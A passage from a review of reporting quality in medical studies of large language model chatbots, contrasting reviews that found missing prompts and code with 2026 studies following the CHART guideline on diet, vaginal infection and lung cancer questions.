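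More recent reviews are smaller but found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) reviewed 23 studies using TRIPOD-LLM and found that researchers often omitted details of the model and prompts and seldom shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) reviewed eight studies. None printed its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models.

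Some 2026 studies that followed CHART show better reporting. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which compares five chatbots on questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, includes the reason for its sample size and a completed checklist. It also records the chatbots' settings and specifies that it compares the products as users see them, rather than the underlying models. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* gave five chatbots the same 61 questions about a vaginal infection, used paired comparisons and described the study as exploratory.

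*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* names safety as its primary outcome and lists seven secondary outcomes. It cautions against treating its findings as permanent rankings, because they describe what the public chatbots produced during a particular period.
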